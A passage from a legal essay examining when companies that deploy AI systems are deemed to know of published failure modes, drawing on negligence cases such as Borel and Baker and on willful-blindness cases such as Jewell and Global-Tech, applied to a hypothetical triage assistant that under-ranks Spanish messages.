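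Schreiber also held that in strict-liability cases about warnings, the defendant must prove that the information was not reasonably available or obtainable. The defendant bears this burden because it is the expert, often tests its own products and profits from selling them. European producers carry a similar burden. In negligence cases, the injured person must prove that the defendant should have known. The triage patient would therefore have to show that the evaluation was online by a certain date and that a reasonable search would have found it.

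Proof of this kind can take a long time. In 1992, when Feldman's case was fifteen years old, the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to consider whether errors in the jury instructions required another retrial.

### Later documents and earlier accidents

Evidence of what people knew often dates from the wrong time. In 1993 a fire damaged a paint store in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, after a circuit breaker failed to trip. The manufacturer had made the breaker in 1974, so the owner and the insurers had to show that the company should have known that year that such breakers could bind. They offered an engineering standard from 1975. In *Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation, Inc* (2002), the Court of Appeals of Mississippi upheld the standard's exclusion, mainly because the plaintiffs had produced it at noon on the last day of the trial. Their expert on the earlier period had not read the standards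 of the time and had reasoned backward from the five-year cycle on which committees revise them.

Judge Irving added that the 1975 standard would not have proved the point anyway, because knowledge that became widely available when the standard was published had not necessarily been widespread before. This was a side remark by an intermediate court, but it is sensible, since a committee's document records what some people already knew and doesn't show how many others knew it.

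In a survey of reported cases, Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) found the same caution elsewhere, though courts were more willing to admit a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. Likewise, an AI evaluation published after a patient's injury cannot show that the hospital group should have known of the failure mode beforehand, but it may well show that the group could have tested for it, if the evaluators needed only a set of messages in two languages.

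Earlier accidents raise the opposite problem, because they happened early enough to give notice but may concern something else. Danny Crawford managed a supermarket's meat department and lost an arm to the unguarded blade of a commercial saw. A jury awarded him and his wife $4,050,000 against the manufacturer, according to Justia, a legal-information site. In *Crawford v. ITW Food Equipment Group, LLC* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the trial judge's rulings on evidence. The disputed evidence included reports on earlier accidents by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. Hurwitz and Lu cite the case as authority that such reports can be relevant to notice.

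A party that wants a jury to hear about earlier accidents must usually show that they happened under substantially similar conditions. Judges also consider how long ago the accidents happened and whether evidence of them would prejudice the jury more than inform it, according to the digest of *Crawford* by Midpage, a legal-research service. Without the similarity rule, a plaintiff could use unrelated accidents to make the defendant look generally careless. Many courts require less similarity when the plaintiff offers the accidents only to show that the defendant had notice, because an accident can be a good reason to inspect a machine even if it turns out to have had a different cause.

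Cruise lines often argue about whether earlier accidents were similar, and they resemble deployers more than saw manufacturers do because they operate equipment in front of customers. The Eleventh Circuit (2022) confirmed in a claim against Carnival that a passenger hurt by an ordinary hazard must show that the line had actual or constructive notice of it. The Eleventh Circuit (2020) described an earlier claim, in which the hazard was a raised metal threshold in an aerobics room on Deck 11. The passenger's expert pointed to falls at similar thresholds on Deck 10, where Carnival had put up warnings, but conceded that those thresholds were higher. Carnival replied that it had no record of anyone else tripping on the Deck 11 threshold in the preceding five years.

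Two hospitals that run the same version of a model run identical copies, which makes similarity easier to establish, but each may have given the model different instructions, which makes it harder. A report that the triage assistant had under-ranked Spanish messages at another hospital would be close to an earlier fall at the same threshold, while a report that a different chatbot had mistranslated a Spanish menu would not. A lack of earlier reports also means little if nobody was in a position to notice the failures. Carnival could expect a passenger who tripped to tell someone, but a patient whose message was ranked too low may never find out.

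### How often must a company look?

None of these cases tells a company how often to search. Workplace and drug regulators have had to be more definite.

When OSHA accuses an employer of breaking a specific safety rule, it must show that the employer knew of the dangerous condition or could have known of it with "reasonable diligence". The employer already has the rule, so diligence mostly means inspecting its own premises and supervising its own staff. The equivalent for a deployer is running its own tests of an AI system in the setting where it uses the system.

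Where no specific rule covers a danger, the employer must still keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, the government has to show that the employer knew of the hazard. Proof that the employer's industry recognized it can also be enough. One paper would rarely make a hazard "recognized," but guidance from a hospital association might.

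A general rule on protective equipment is narrower still. A man drowned after falling from a dock in Tampa that he was pressure-washing without a flotation device. The inspector found no earlier falls but learned that two colleagues had chosen to wear flotation devices for the same job, according to Justia's *C&W Facility Services, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor* (2022). Following its precedents, the Eleventh Circuit required the government to prove either that such equipment was customary in the industry or that the employer actually knew it was needed. The government presented no evidence of a custom. By that standard, a hospital group could ignore a published evaluation until other hospitals had acted on it.

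Companies licensed to sell medicines in Europe must check the scientific literature for reports of side effects. Regulators expect them to search the main databases at least once a week. Once a company learns of a serious case, it generally has 15 days to report it. For several hundred widely used substances, the European Medicines Agency does the searching itself, so the many companies that sell the same older drug don't all have to search the same journals.

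Drug makers can search the literature weekly because every author uses the same chemical name for a drug and regulators name the databases to search. AI has no such common names or designated databases. Evaluations identify models by version numbers that may not appear in a customer's contract, and they are scattered across developers' sites, universities' pages and news reports. A court that required a hospital group to search as often as a drug maker does would be demanding a search that nobody has yet made routine. The demand would be much more reasonable if some body did for AI models what the Medicines Agency does for old drugs.

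### The hospital group's evaluation

Five considerations recur in these cases, none of them decisive alone.

| Consideration | Where it mattered | The evaluation of the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | The American papers in *Roe*; the Manchurian journal | Free online, for anyone who knows which model the assistant uses |
| Authority | A leading textbook in *Roe*; a single *Lancet* report in the Charing Cross case | One outside evaluation, as yet unrepeated |
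| Specificity | Other tetracyclines in *Feldman*; alcohol instead of phenol in *Roe* | Names the model, the language and the direction of the error, but not the assistant |
| Time to react | Lederle's extra year of sales without a warning | Four months |
| Severity | Paralysis in *Roe*; cancer in *Stokes* | Delayed treatment for urgent patients |

Severity and specificity favor the patient. The group's best point is authority, since the evaluation is a single report and English judges excused a doctor for missing a single report. But how much authority a finding needs should depend on how much the reader would have to do in response. Swanwick's weighing of risk against cost implies that weak evidence can justify an easy precaution, even if it could not justify a burdensome one. One unrepeated evaluation would be thin grounds for switching the assistant off but ample grounds for spending a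 few days comparing messages, and the result would be far better evidence than the evaluation itself.

Whether the group had time to act depends on how often a reasonable group would search for evaluations. If it searched every month, it would find the evaluation within a month of publication and have at least three months left to act. If it searched once a year, on a date unrelated to the publication, the chance that a search fell within the four months after publication would be one in three. The patient's lawyer would argue for monthly searches because the software sorts sick people, and the group would point to how often other hospitals search. The publication date is the earliest possible date of notice, and a court that followed *Stokes* would probably settle on a later one.

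Accessibility is the most uncertain point. If the contract or the vendor's documents named the model, the group could have searched for it, and a court would have little sympathy if the group had not. If neither named it, the patient would have to argue that a careful hospital asks its vendor which model it is buying. That seems a modest expectation, but none of these cases establishes it.

### The objection from hindsight

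After an accident, the relevant document is easy to find because the patient's lawyer knows to search for evaluations of how the model handles urgent messages in Spanish. Before the accident, the hospital group would have had to search for anything that might go wrong, in any language, with every piece of software it used, and the finding that mattered would not have stood out among hundreds of others. Denning feared that if courts blamed doctors for everything that went wrong, doctors would "think more of their own safety than of the good of their patients". A hospital that feared blame for every unread paper might reasonably decide to use no AI at all, including systems that would have helped its patients.

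The objection is strong against any rule that counts a finding as known merely because it was in print, but weaker against the rule that courts actually apply. In *Roe*, two men had been paralyzed and an explanation of the danger had been published by the time of the trial, yet the judges still found for the hospital. In *Feldman*, the manufacturer's expert argued that only hindsight made the link between the drug and the stains look clear in 1962, but the company's own letter from that year showed he was wrong. Dated documents are the best protection against hindsight, and they can help either side.

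There is a further reason to rely on documents in AI cases. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot foresee AI failures by common sense, because the systems err in ways that people do not. A manager can guess that a worn brake will fail, but would not guess that software fluent in Spanish under-rates the urgency of what it reads. Before such a failure is published, a deployer's ignorance of it is therefore easier to excuse than a van owner's ignorance of worn brakes. Afterward, the published finding may be the only thing that makes the injury foreseeable, so whether the deployer should have found it matters more than it would in a case about brakes.

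*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, goes further and proposes relaxing the foreseeability test in favor of people injured by autonomous AI agents. It argues that developers chose to build systems that are hard to predict and should not benefit from that unpredictability. Whatever its merits against developers, the argument does not apply to a hospital that did not make that choice.

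A court can also test for hindsight by repeating the search as the group would have made it before the injury. The search should cover only pages that existed then and use only terms the group had reason to use, such as the names of the assistant and the model with the word "safety" or "triage". If the evaluation appears near the top of the results, finding it took little hindsight. If it appears only once someone adds "Spanish", the patient's case relies on knowledge that came from the injury. The court should also consider the other results, since the group could more easily have discounted the evaluation if three others had found no difference between languages.

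The experiment becomes less reliable with time because web pages change and disappear, so a dated record of the group's own searches would be better evidence than any reconstruction. If the record showed that monthly searches for the model by name had missed the evaluation, the patient's lawyer would have to explain why a reasonable hospital would have searched differently.

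## How much is a company that uses a product expected to know, compared with its maker?

Courts expect a more thorough search from a product's maker than from anyone else. The best-known American statement of this standard is *Clarence Borel, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation et al* (1973), usually called *Borel*, which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under Texas law.

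### The maker as expert

Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until 1969, when doctors found that asbestos dust had scarred his lungs. He died before his case came to trial. The insulation makers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968, but a medical witness testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles had appeared before 1935. The jury found the makers liable, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

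Judge Wisdom held each maker to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A maker must keep up with the science, and the law presumes it knows what the science shows. It must also test its products and do research in proportion to the danger, and may not wait for others to report the harm. None of these makers had tested their insulation's effects on the workers who handled it.

Because a maker has a duty to test, its constructive knowledge can include facts that nobody has published. If reasonable testing would have shown a developer that its model under-rates Spanish messages, the lack of an outside evaluation is no defense. A deployer without a general duty to test is expected to know about complaints and other warning signs it receives, but otherwise little beyond published findings.

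An expert must also read research critically. The makers relied on a 1945 survey of shipyard workers that found only three cases of the disease and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had done the work for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes at least that long to appear. A clinic manager who missed a similar flaw in a reassuring evaluation of an AI model would be much easier to excuse than a developer who missed it.

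*Borel* left open what the users of a product should know, because the contractors who bought the insulation were not defendants and the court had no need to judge their knowledge. The makers argued that the contractors should have warned their own workers. Judge Wisdom rejected this because a seller's warning must be designed to reach the people at risk, even when another business stands in between. He added that a maker is generally not liable when an intermediary learns of the danger, deliberately ignores it and passes the product on without a warning.

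### Trained users

Under the *sophisticated user* doctrine, a maker need not warn trained people about dangers already known in their trade. The Supreme Court of California adopted the doctrine in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). William Keith Johnson, an air-conditioning technician, had repaired pipes with a torch, and heat turns leftover refrigerant into phosgene, a poisonous gas. He blamed the gas for his lung disease and sued the maker of one of the units for failing to warn him.

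Johnson said he had never heard of phosgene and had read the refrigerant's safety sheet without realizing he should not heat the refrigerant. He still lost, because the trade had known of the danger since 1931 and federal regulators required certified technicians like him to understand what refrigerants turn into when heated. Justice Chin reasoned that a maker cannot find out what each user has misread or forgotten, and that people who present themselves as trained are claiming to have the knowledge that comes with the training. The court judged what such users should have known at the time of the injury, although the unit dated from 1965.

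The doctrine protects makers from claims by users but does not make users liable to anyone else. Some federal courts have refused to apply it to strict-liability claims under Michigan and New Jersey law. A patient could still use its reasoning to argue that a company that presents itself as an expert should be judged as one.

It is hard to decide what the company is expert in. A nurse's license is evidence of skill at judging urgency, but not of knowing how software misjudges it. The danger in *Johnson* was also common knowledge in the trade, which is a much stricter test than publication. The tendency of chatbots to invent facts would meet that test in almost any trade, but a failure reported only in a single four-month-old evaluation of a triage model would not.

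### Relying on the maker

A seller that gives a sufficient warning may assume that the buyer will read and follow it, according to a comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts that the Supreme Court of California quoted. A hospital group whose vendor had warned it about Spanish messages would therefore have a weak excuse for not knowing, even if an administrator had left the warning unread in an inbox.

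A company that uses a product is in a stronger position when the maker has given no warning, because a buyer can reasonably assume that a reputable vendor would mention a serious defect it had found. That assumption depends on how well the vendor tests and how openly it reports the results. AI developers leave much out of their documents, so if a vendor doesn't mention Spanish, that is weak evidence that anyone tested the product in it. The assumption also weakens once someone else publishes a contrary result. After the Michigan study, a hospital needed a reason to keep relying on Epic's figures for its sepsis model.

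### The knitting factories

Under *Stokes*, more can be required of an employer that knows more than most, and American negligence law also takes a defendant's special skill or knowledge into account. The hardest question is what counts as greater knowledge when everyone can read the same documents. The UK Supreme Court's judges disagreed about this in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* (2011), a case about companies that ran noisy machines.

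Mrs. Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years she worked in noise that averaged about 85 decibels over the day, and it slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice treated noise below 90 decibels as acceptable, though the code warned that some risk remained. From 1976, anyone willing to work through a published British standard could estimate that risk.

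The trial judge, Inglis, decided test cases against four companies. He held that an average employer could rely on the code until a government consultation paper made the terms of a 1986 European directive, which required more protection, generally known. The paper came out in 1987, and comments closed in mid-1988. He allowed about two years to organize ear protection, so liability began on January 1, 1990, when new regulations took effect. Two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood the risk by the beginning of 1983, so he gave them until the beginning of 1985. The Court of Appeal chose earlier dates, but the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's by three votes to two.

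| Company | What it knew | Potentially liable from: trial judge and Supreme Court | Potentially liable from: Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtaulds | Its lawyers and medical officer recommended ear protection at 85 to 90 decibels in 1983 | Start of 1985 | Late 1983 |
| Pretty Polly | A memo of December 1982 listed the risk of hearing damage by noise level and years of exposure | Start of 1985 | Late 1983 |
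| Quantum, responsible for Mrs. Baker's employer | A risk manager knew that Europe had proposed a lower limit, but nobody assessed the risk | January 1990 | Late 1983 |
| Guy Warwick | No evidence that anyone had heard of the 1972 code | January 1990 | January 1988 |

Mrs. Baker therefore lost. Had she worked for Courtaulds in the same noise, she could have recovered for the damage done from 1985 onward.

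Lord Mance thought the separate date for the two larger companies was wrong. The figures in Pretty Polly's memo came from a 1975 international standard that any employer could have consulted. In his view the two companies knew nothing new and had only taken the published risk more seriously, so the trial judge, Judge Inglis, was blaming them "for ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". Inglis had admitted that it was unattractive to treat companies with safety departments and medical officers more harshly than those that "wallow in relative ignorance".

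Lord Dyson replied that the two companies were liable because they had themselves concluded that the official limit was no longer acceptable. Lord Saville agreed with both judgments. The two dissenters would have made employers liable from the late 1970s, so Lord Mance accepted that his view had no majority and the earlier date stood. *Factory fit*, in the Solicitors Journal, reports that claims over noise between 85 and 90 decibels now run from 1990 unless the employer had above-average knowledge.

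The judges disagree less than they appear to. Mance accepted that a higher standard is fair when a company's extra resources or diligence produce fresh knowledge. Both judges would therefore hold a bank to a higher standard than its competitors if it tested its own chatbot and found a new failure mode. They would have disagreed about a bank that did nothing after its staff read the same public evaluation as everyone else and wrote a memo recommending a fix.

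*Baker* also shows how much an official standard can protect an average company from liability despite published evidence of risk. Dyson noted that this protection can fail, for instance if heavy lobbying has weakened the standard or newer science has made it out of date. Few AI failure modes have an official standard comparable to the 90-decibel limit. A vendor's recommended settings are a poor substitute, since the vendor has an interest in selling the product, whereas an expert committee carefully drew up the code in *Baker*.

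### When a deployer becomes a maker

A company can take on a maker's responsibilities without making every part of the product. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a New York case in the Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a car collapsed because one wheel was made of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable manufacturer and had not inspected it. The court held that Buick, as a manufacturer and not merely a dealer, was responsible for the finished car.

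The triage vendor is in Buick's position, because it built its assistant on another company's model. The hospital group would be too if it had built the assistant itself. Smaller changes are harder to classify. A bank that tells a chatbot to discuss only loans is hardly its manufacturer, but connecting the chatbot to customers' accounts creates dangers that the model's developer had no chance to test for. A sensible approach is to expect a deployer to take a maker's care over whatever it changed or added.

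The sophisticated user doctrine points the same way. In *Fierro v. International Harvester* (1982), which the Supreme Court of California discusses, a packaging company bought a truck with only an engine, cab and chassis, and fitted a refrigeration unit. The truck later crashed and burned, killing the driver. In a remark that did not decide the case, the appeals court wrote that such a buyer did not need to be told that sparks can ignite gasoline. The truck's fuel tanks were in plain view, but a company that connects a language model to its email cannot see that the model is open to prompt injection. Whether the same reasoning applies to that company therefore depends on how well known the danger is.

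Rebranding can have a similar effect. Under section 400 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company that puts out another's product as its own is liable as if it were the maker. This rule could apply to a bank that gave a vendor's chatbot the bank's own name, if a court accepted that the software was a product and that the bank was supplying it to customers. A hospital that uses an AI assistant only internally is much less likely to be liable under this rule.

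Deployers also take on more responsibility when they use a system for a purpose that its developer excluded. Rane describes software designed to help with bail decisions that its sellers later marketed for sentencing, and proposes a review whenever someone uses a model for an untested purpose. If a clinic pastes patients' messages into a general chatbot whose terms rule out medical use, it has been told that the developer does not stand behind that use, so it has no one else's testing to rely on. Similarly, under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer can become the legal "provider" of a "high-risk" system by rebranding it, substantially modifying it, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

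### Who can foresee an AI failure?

Rane argues that developers can foresee AI failures but ordinary users cannot. People tend to treat fluent language as a sign of good judgment, so they have little reason to expect strange errors from a system that writes well. Developers have the time and computing power to look for such errors, and they know their systems will surprise them. Rane notes that the law often holds the better-informed party to a higher standard. For example, courts may presume negligence because the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that society relies heavily on the most advanced developers to discover the risks of their own models.

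The argument is strongest for failures that nobody has published. Rane goes too far in writing that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reveal no testing of how their systems go wrong, because OpenAI has published such figures for o3. Once a system card describes a failure, a user who reads the card can foresee it too.

A contrast between creators and consumers also leaves out deployers such as the hospital group. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) include them in *Operational Agency*, arguing that an AI system's autonomy obscures what developers, deployers and users could each foresee. They propose mapping how each party contributed to the harm so that courts can divide the blame.

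The main reply on behalf of injured people is that only the deployer knows the setting. Hospitals needed different alert thresholds for the sepsis model, and Epic could not have set them without data on each hospital's patients. In the triage case, the model's developer is best placed to discover that the model under-rates messages in Spanish, but only the hospital group knows how many of its patients write in Spanish and whether a nurse rereads the messages at the bottom of the queue. The developer's advantage is a good reason to excuse the group for not discovering the failure, but not for ignoring its consequences once someone has published the failure.

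### A bank and a clinic

Suppose an evaluation reports that a popular language model makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. A large bank has built its customer chatbot on the model and has its own AI team. A clinic with two doctors has bought a finished triage assistant that runs on the same model under another name.

The bank chose the model, so it knows what to search for. Its team can judge whether the evaluation is sound and can rerun past conversations in both languages. Because the bank assembled the chatbot itself, it could not excuse a failure to inspect the chatbot by citing the developer's reputation. Any test results would be new knowledge of the kind that Mance and Dyson both thought should raise the standard.

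The clinic has less expertise, but its mistakes can do more harm. *Baker* suggests that it would still be expected to know as much as the average company, despite its small size. Guy Warwick had fewer than 400 employees and apparently didn't know the 1972 code existed, but Inglis held that it should have known of the risk by the same date as the much larger Quantum. Size matters more to the choice of precautions, because Swanwick's test takes their expense into account. A court probably wouldn't expect two doctors to find the evaluation or to test hundreds of paired messages.

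Doctors who use an AI assistant could reasonably be expected to read the vendor's documents, take patients' complaints seriously and ask the vendor whether anyone had tested the assistant in Spanish. If the vendor said no, the doctors could read the Spanish messages themselves.

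## When is choosing not to find out treated as knowing?

Suppose the two doctors were already fairly sure that the assistant under-rated Spanish messages, but decided not to ask their vendor whether anyone had tested it in Spanish, so that nobody could later show that they knew. In a negligence claim this would hardly matter, because the patient only has to prove that the doctors should have known. It matters under the criminal and civil statutes that require knowledge, where not knowing can be a complete defense.

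Courts answer that defense with the doctrine of *willful blindness*, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. American judges developed the doctrine largely in drug cases, and for fifty years they have disagreed about how much suspicion it requires and whether doing nothing can count as avoidance.

### The secret compartment

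In a Tijuana bar, a stranger who called himself Ray offered two men $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. One refused because it "didn't sound right". The other, Jewell, agreed. He checked the glove box, under the front seat and the trunk, where he noticed an unexplained gap, but he looked no further. At the border, customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana in a compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

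In *United States v. Jewell*, the trial judge told the jury it could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction. Browning (1976) reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He also worried that drug couriers would otherwise avoid learning what they were carrying and then testify truthfully that they did not know.

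Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three colleagues. He argued that when a statute says "knowingly", judges may not substitute another state of mind because they find it equally bad. He was willing to use the Model Penal Code's definition of knowing a fact, but the jury instruction left out both its requirement that the defendant be aware of a high probability and its exception for a defendant who actually believed otherwise. Without the first, Kennedy wrote, the instruction would cover a child who gets a gift-wrapped package from his mother in Mexico and decides not to peek. Without the second, a jury might convict Jewell because a reasonable person would have searched the car more thoroughly. Kennedy also objected that the instruction allowed the jury to convict a man it believed to be truly ignorant.

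Kennedy's view lost, but the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions now include his first two points. *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance* requires that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact was true. It also rules out a finding of knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". A bank that installs a vendor's chatbot without examining it is like the child with the package, unless someone at the bank already thinks something is wrong with it.

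### The landlord who did not drive past

Nicholas Janis owned two houses on one lot in a Chicago suburb and rented the smaller to a bookmaker. An illegal gambling business took bets there by telephone for about eight months. Janis was guilty of aiding the business only if he knew what the house was being used for. The trial judge gave the jury an "ostrich instruction", which allowed it to infer knowledge if Janis strongly suspected the truth and avoided finding out for fear of what he would learn.

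Prosecutors pointed out that Janis never drove by the house to look, though it was just off his road to work. In *United States v. Giovanetti*, Posner (1990) held for the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, that this was not avoidance. Janis lacked curiosity, but he "did nothing to prevent the truth from being communicated to him". It would have been avoidance if the house had stood on his usual road and he had changed his route for fear of what he might see. Constructive notice was not enough for this crime, so it made no difference that a reasonable landlord might have asked questions. The court gave Janis a new trial.

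Posner accepted that avoidance could be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was a defendant in an earlier case who must have believed that some scotch was stolen and refused to find out for sure. Such avoidance is hard to prove because the only outward sign is that the person did not ask.

### Does the reason matter?

Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson when Border Patrol agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets. She had noticed a smell of detergent before setting out and had not believed her aunt's explanation that fabric softener had spilled. She testified that she suspected drugs only after the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to stop and look. On appeal she argued that the jury should have been required to find that her motive for staying ignorant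 was to have a defense.

In *United States v. Heredia*, Kozinski (2007) held for the Ninth Circuit that motive is not a separate requirement of deliberate ignorance. He reasoned that the word "deliberately" already protects people who fail to investigate because of danger, coercion or the lack of a meaningful choice. Judge Kleinfeld agreed with the result but not the rule. He observed that FedEx must know that some of its parcels contain drugs, and that it leaves them sealed to save time and money and to avoid offending customers. He thought the majority's rule would make FedEx a felon.

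Kleinfeld's concern applies to almost every deployer, since deployers nearly always have a commercial reason not to test. Under *Heredia*, a company that deliberately chose ignorance cannot defend itself by showing that it did so to save money. But FedEx would probably be safe even without a motive requirement, because it has no reason to think any particular parcel is likely to contain drugs.

### The copied fryer

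In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply deep fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the product carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not say that it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and reported no problem.

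SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent, which requires knowledge. The lower court had found it sufficient that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court called this test too weak and set out two requirements for willful blindness:

1. The defendant must personally think it highly probable that the fact is true.
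2. The defendant must deliberately do something to avoid finding out.

The Court explained that together these requirements demand more than recklessness or negligence. Pentalpha lost even under this stricter test. Its president was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products for overseas markets usually lack US markings. The Court could see no reason for him to withhold information from the lawyer other than "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before applied this criminal-law doctrine to a civil patent case.

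Kennedy, now a Justice, was the only dissenter. He repeated that willful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is not so. He also doubted that avoidance is always as bad as knowing, and gave the example of a defense lawyer who avoids learning whether a client's testimony is false. He added that the doctrine is often unnecessary, since a jury can treat an effort to avoid evidence as a sign that the defendant already knew. A jury could therefore treat a deployer's deletion of its error logs as a sign that it knew about the errors, even if the judge dislikes the doctrine.

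### What the company believed at the time

The threshold is lower for companies that bill the government. The False Claims Act punishes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for payment, and it defines that word to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court defined deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to confirm it. A substantial risk is easier to prove than the "high probability" required in *Global-Tech*.

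Two whistleblowers accused pharmacy companies of reporting their full retail prices to government health programs as "usual and customary", although customers could often pay less through discount programs. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies because their reading of the phrase was objectively reasonable, even if they had not believed it. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. Whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it thought when it submitted the claim, not on what a reasonable person might have thought or what the defendant thought afterward.

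Suppose a hospital uses AI to choose the billing codes it sends to Medicare and, according to an evaluation, the model tends to choose codes that pay too much. A manager reads the evaluation, thinks it probably applies to the hospital's system, and calls off an audit. Under *Schutte*, a lawyer could not help the hospital by arguing later that the evaluation could reasonably be read as covering only an older version. But the rule protects a manager who honestly, if foolishly, thought the evaluation irrelevant, if a jury believes this was the manager's view at the time.

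The whistleblowers lost at trial in March 2025. The jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that the government had lost no money as a result, so the company was not liable, according to Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025). The judge refused a new trial that November, as Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers' Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025) reported, and both sides appealed.

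### Can an unread finding prove belief?

None of these cases involved AI, but their two requirements, belief and avoidance, apply easily to a company that deploys it. A published finding matters much less for proving belief than for proving negligence. An evaluation's prominence makes it harder to accept that nobody at the company had heard of it, but if nobody had, the evaluation cannot show what anyone there believed.

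People can learn from a document's title without opening it. A manager who receives an email titled "Triage model under-rates urgent messages in Spanish" learns the main result, and leaving the attachment closed begins to look like avoidance. But a manager who receives a 90-page system card with a neutral title learns only that the document exists.

How other people reacted to the same facts may also be evidence of what a defendant suspected. At Janis's trial, a fellow gambler testified that he had suspected the house was used for betting, because of something Janis had told him and a change in the number for placing bets. Posner held that the jury could hear this, because Janis knew at least as much and so had probably drawn the same conclusion. A patient's lawyer might similarly call a manager from another hospital who had read the same email and switched the assistant off. The testimony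 would be worth little if that manager had also seen internal test results.

None of the opinions gives a percentage for a "high" probability. One unrepeated evaluation of the underlying model might persuade a reader that the assistant could well share the problem. That is arguably a substantial risk, which would be enough under the False Claims Act, but the reader would not be nearly sure. Complaints from the company's own staff would bring the reader much closer to being sure. A sincere belief that the vendor had since fixed the problem would defeat the claim, even if the belief was careless.

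### Which acts count as avoidance?

Posner's distinction between not looking and changing one's route to avoid seeing is the most useful guide. The table assumes that someone with authority at the company already thought the failure highly probable.

| What the company did | Why it may be avoidance | What would weaken the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a test report that the vendor had finished | The answer existed, and the company turned it away. | The report covered a different product or version. |
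| Forbade staff to record the system's errors | The ban stopped information that would otherwise have reached managers. | Staff had another channel for reporting errors. |
| Switched off logs | The company destroyed its own means of finding out. | A privacy rule required it, or the company had scheduled it before any complaint. |
| Canceled a planned evaluation | The company left its usual route when the result looked likely to be bad. | The company canceled unrelated projects at the same time. |
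| Hired a tester and withheld the complaints | Pentalpha did much the same to its lawyer. | The tester had asked to work without them. |
| Never arranged a test | It usually is not avoidance. | |

The ban on recording errors is the clearest case, because a company with such a ban could not say, as Janis could, that it had done nothing to keep itself from learning the truth. The ban is also the hardest to explain innocently, whereas a company might switch off logs to protect customers' privacy.

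Whether deleting logs or canceling tests counts as choosing not to find out will often depend on the timing. A company that set a 30-day deletion schedule two years ago was not trying to avoid the findings of last month's evaluation. If it shortened the schedule from a year to 30 days in the week after a complaint, a jury could easily infer that it was trying to avoid knowledge. A company can also keep its managers ignorant by dividing information among departments, though that raises the separate question of what the company knows as a whole.

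### Skipping a cheap check

A company that never tests will usually fall outside the doctrine of willful blindness. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court faulted the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, and most companies that do not test have made no such effort. They may lack money or staff, or may never have thought of testing.

Still, there is a reasonable argument that skipping a cheap, standard check should sometimes be treated as knowing. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Browning quoted in *Jewell*, defined willful blindness to include a suspicious person who "deliberately omits to make further enquiries" out of a wish to remain ignorant. In a footnote to *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court listed appeals courts whose tests it regarded as broadly consistent with its own, and one of those tests is whether the defendant "intentionally failed to investigate".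 In 2016, the Ninth Circuit upheld the use of the doctrine against a man whom strangers had offered $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat at a deserted beach around midnight. It said a jury could reasonably find that failing to inquire in those circumstances was deliberate ignorance. The ruling is not binding precedent, and few software purchases happen in such suspicious circumstances.

Posner's commuting example also supports the argument, because it depends on what the person would normally have done. If a hospital tests all new software in both of its patients' main languages but skips the test for a system it suspects, it has departed from its usual practice, like a commuter who changes route. This reasoning is harder to extend to an entire industry, because a clinic that has never run a check that other clinics run has not departed from its own practice.

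The objection in *Heredia* was that such reasoning creates a duty to investigate that no legislature enacted. Judge Graber, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the doctrine already made knowledge resemble negligence or recklessness. That objection is persuasive against a rule that skipping a standard check always amounts to knowledge, but it is much weaker if the time a check takes is used only as evidence of why a manager skipped it. Lack of time is a believable reason for skipping a six-month check, but if the check would take an afternoon and the manager already expected a bad result, fear of that result is the more likely reason. The claimant would still have to prove separately that the manager expected it.

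### Knowing that some answers will be wrong

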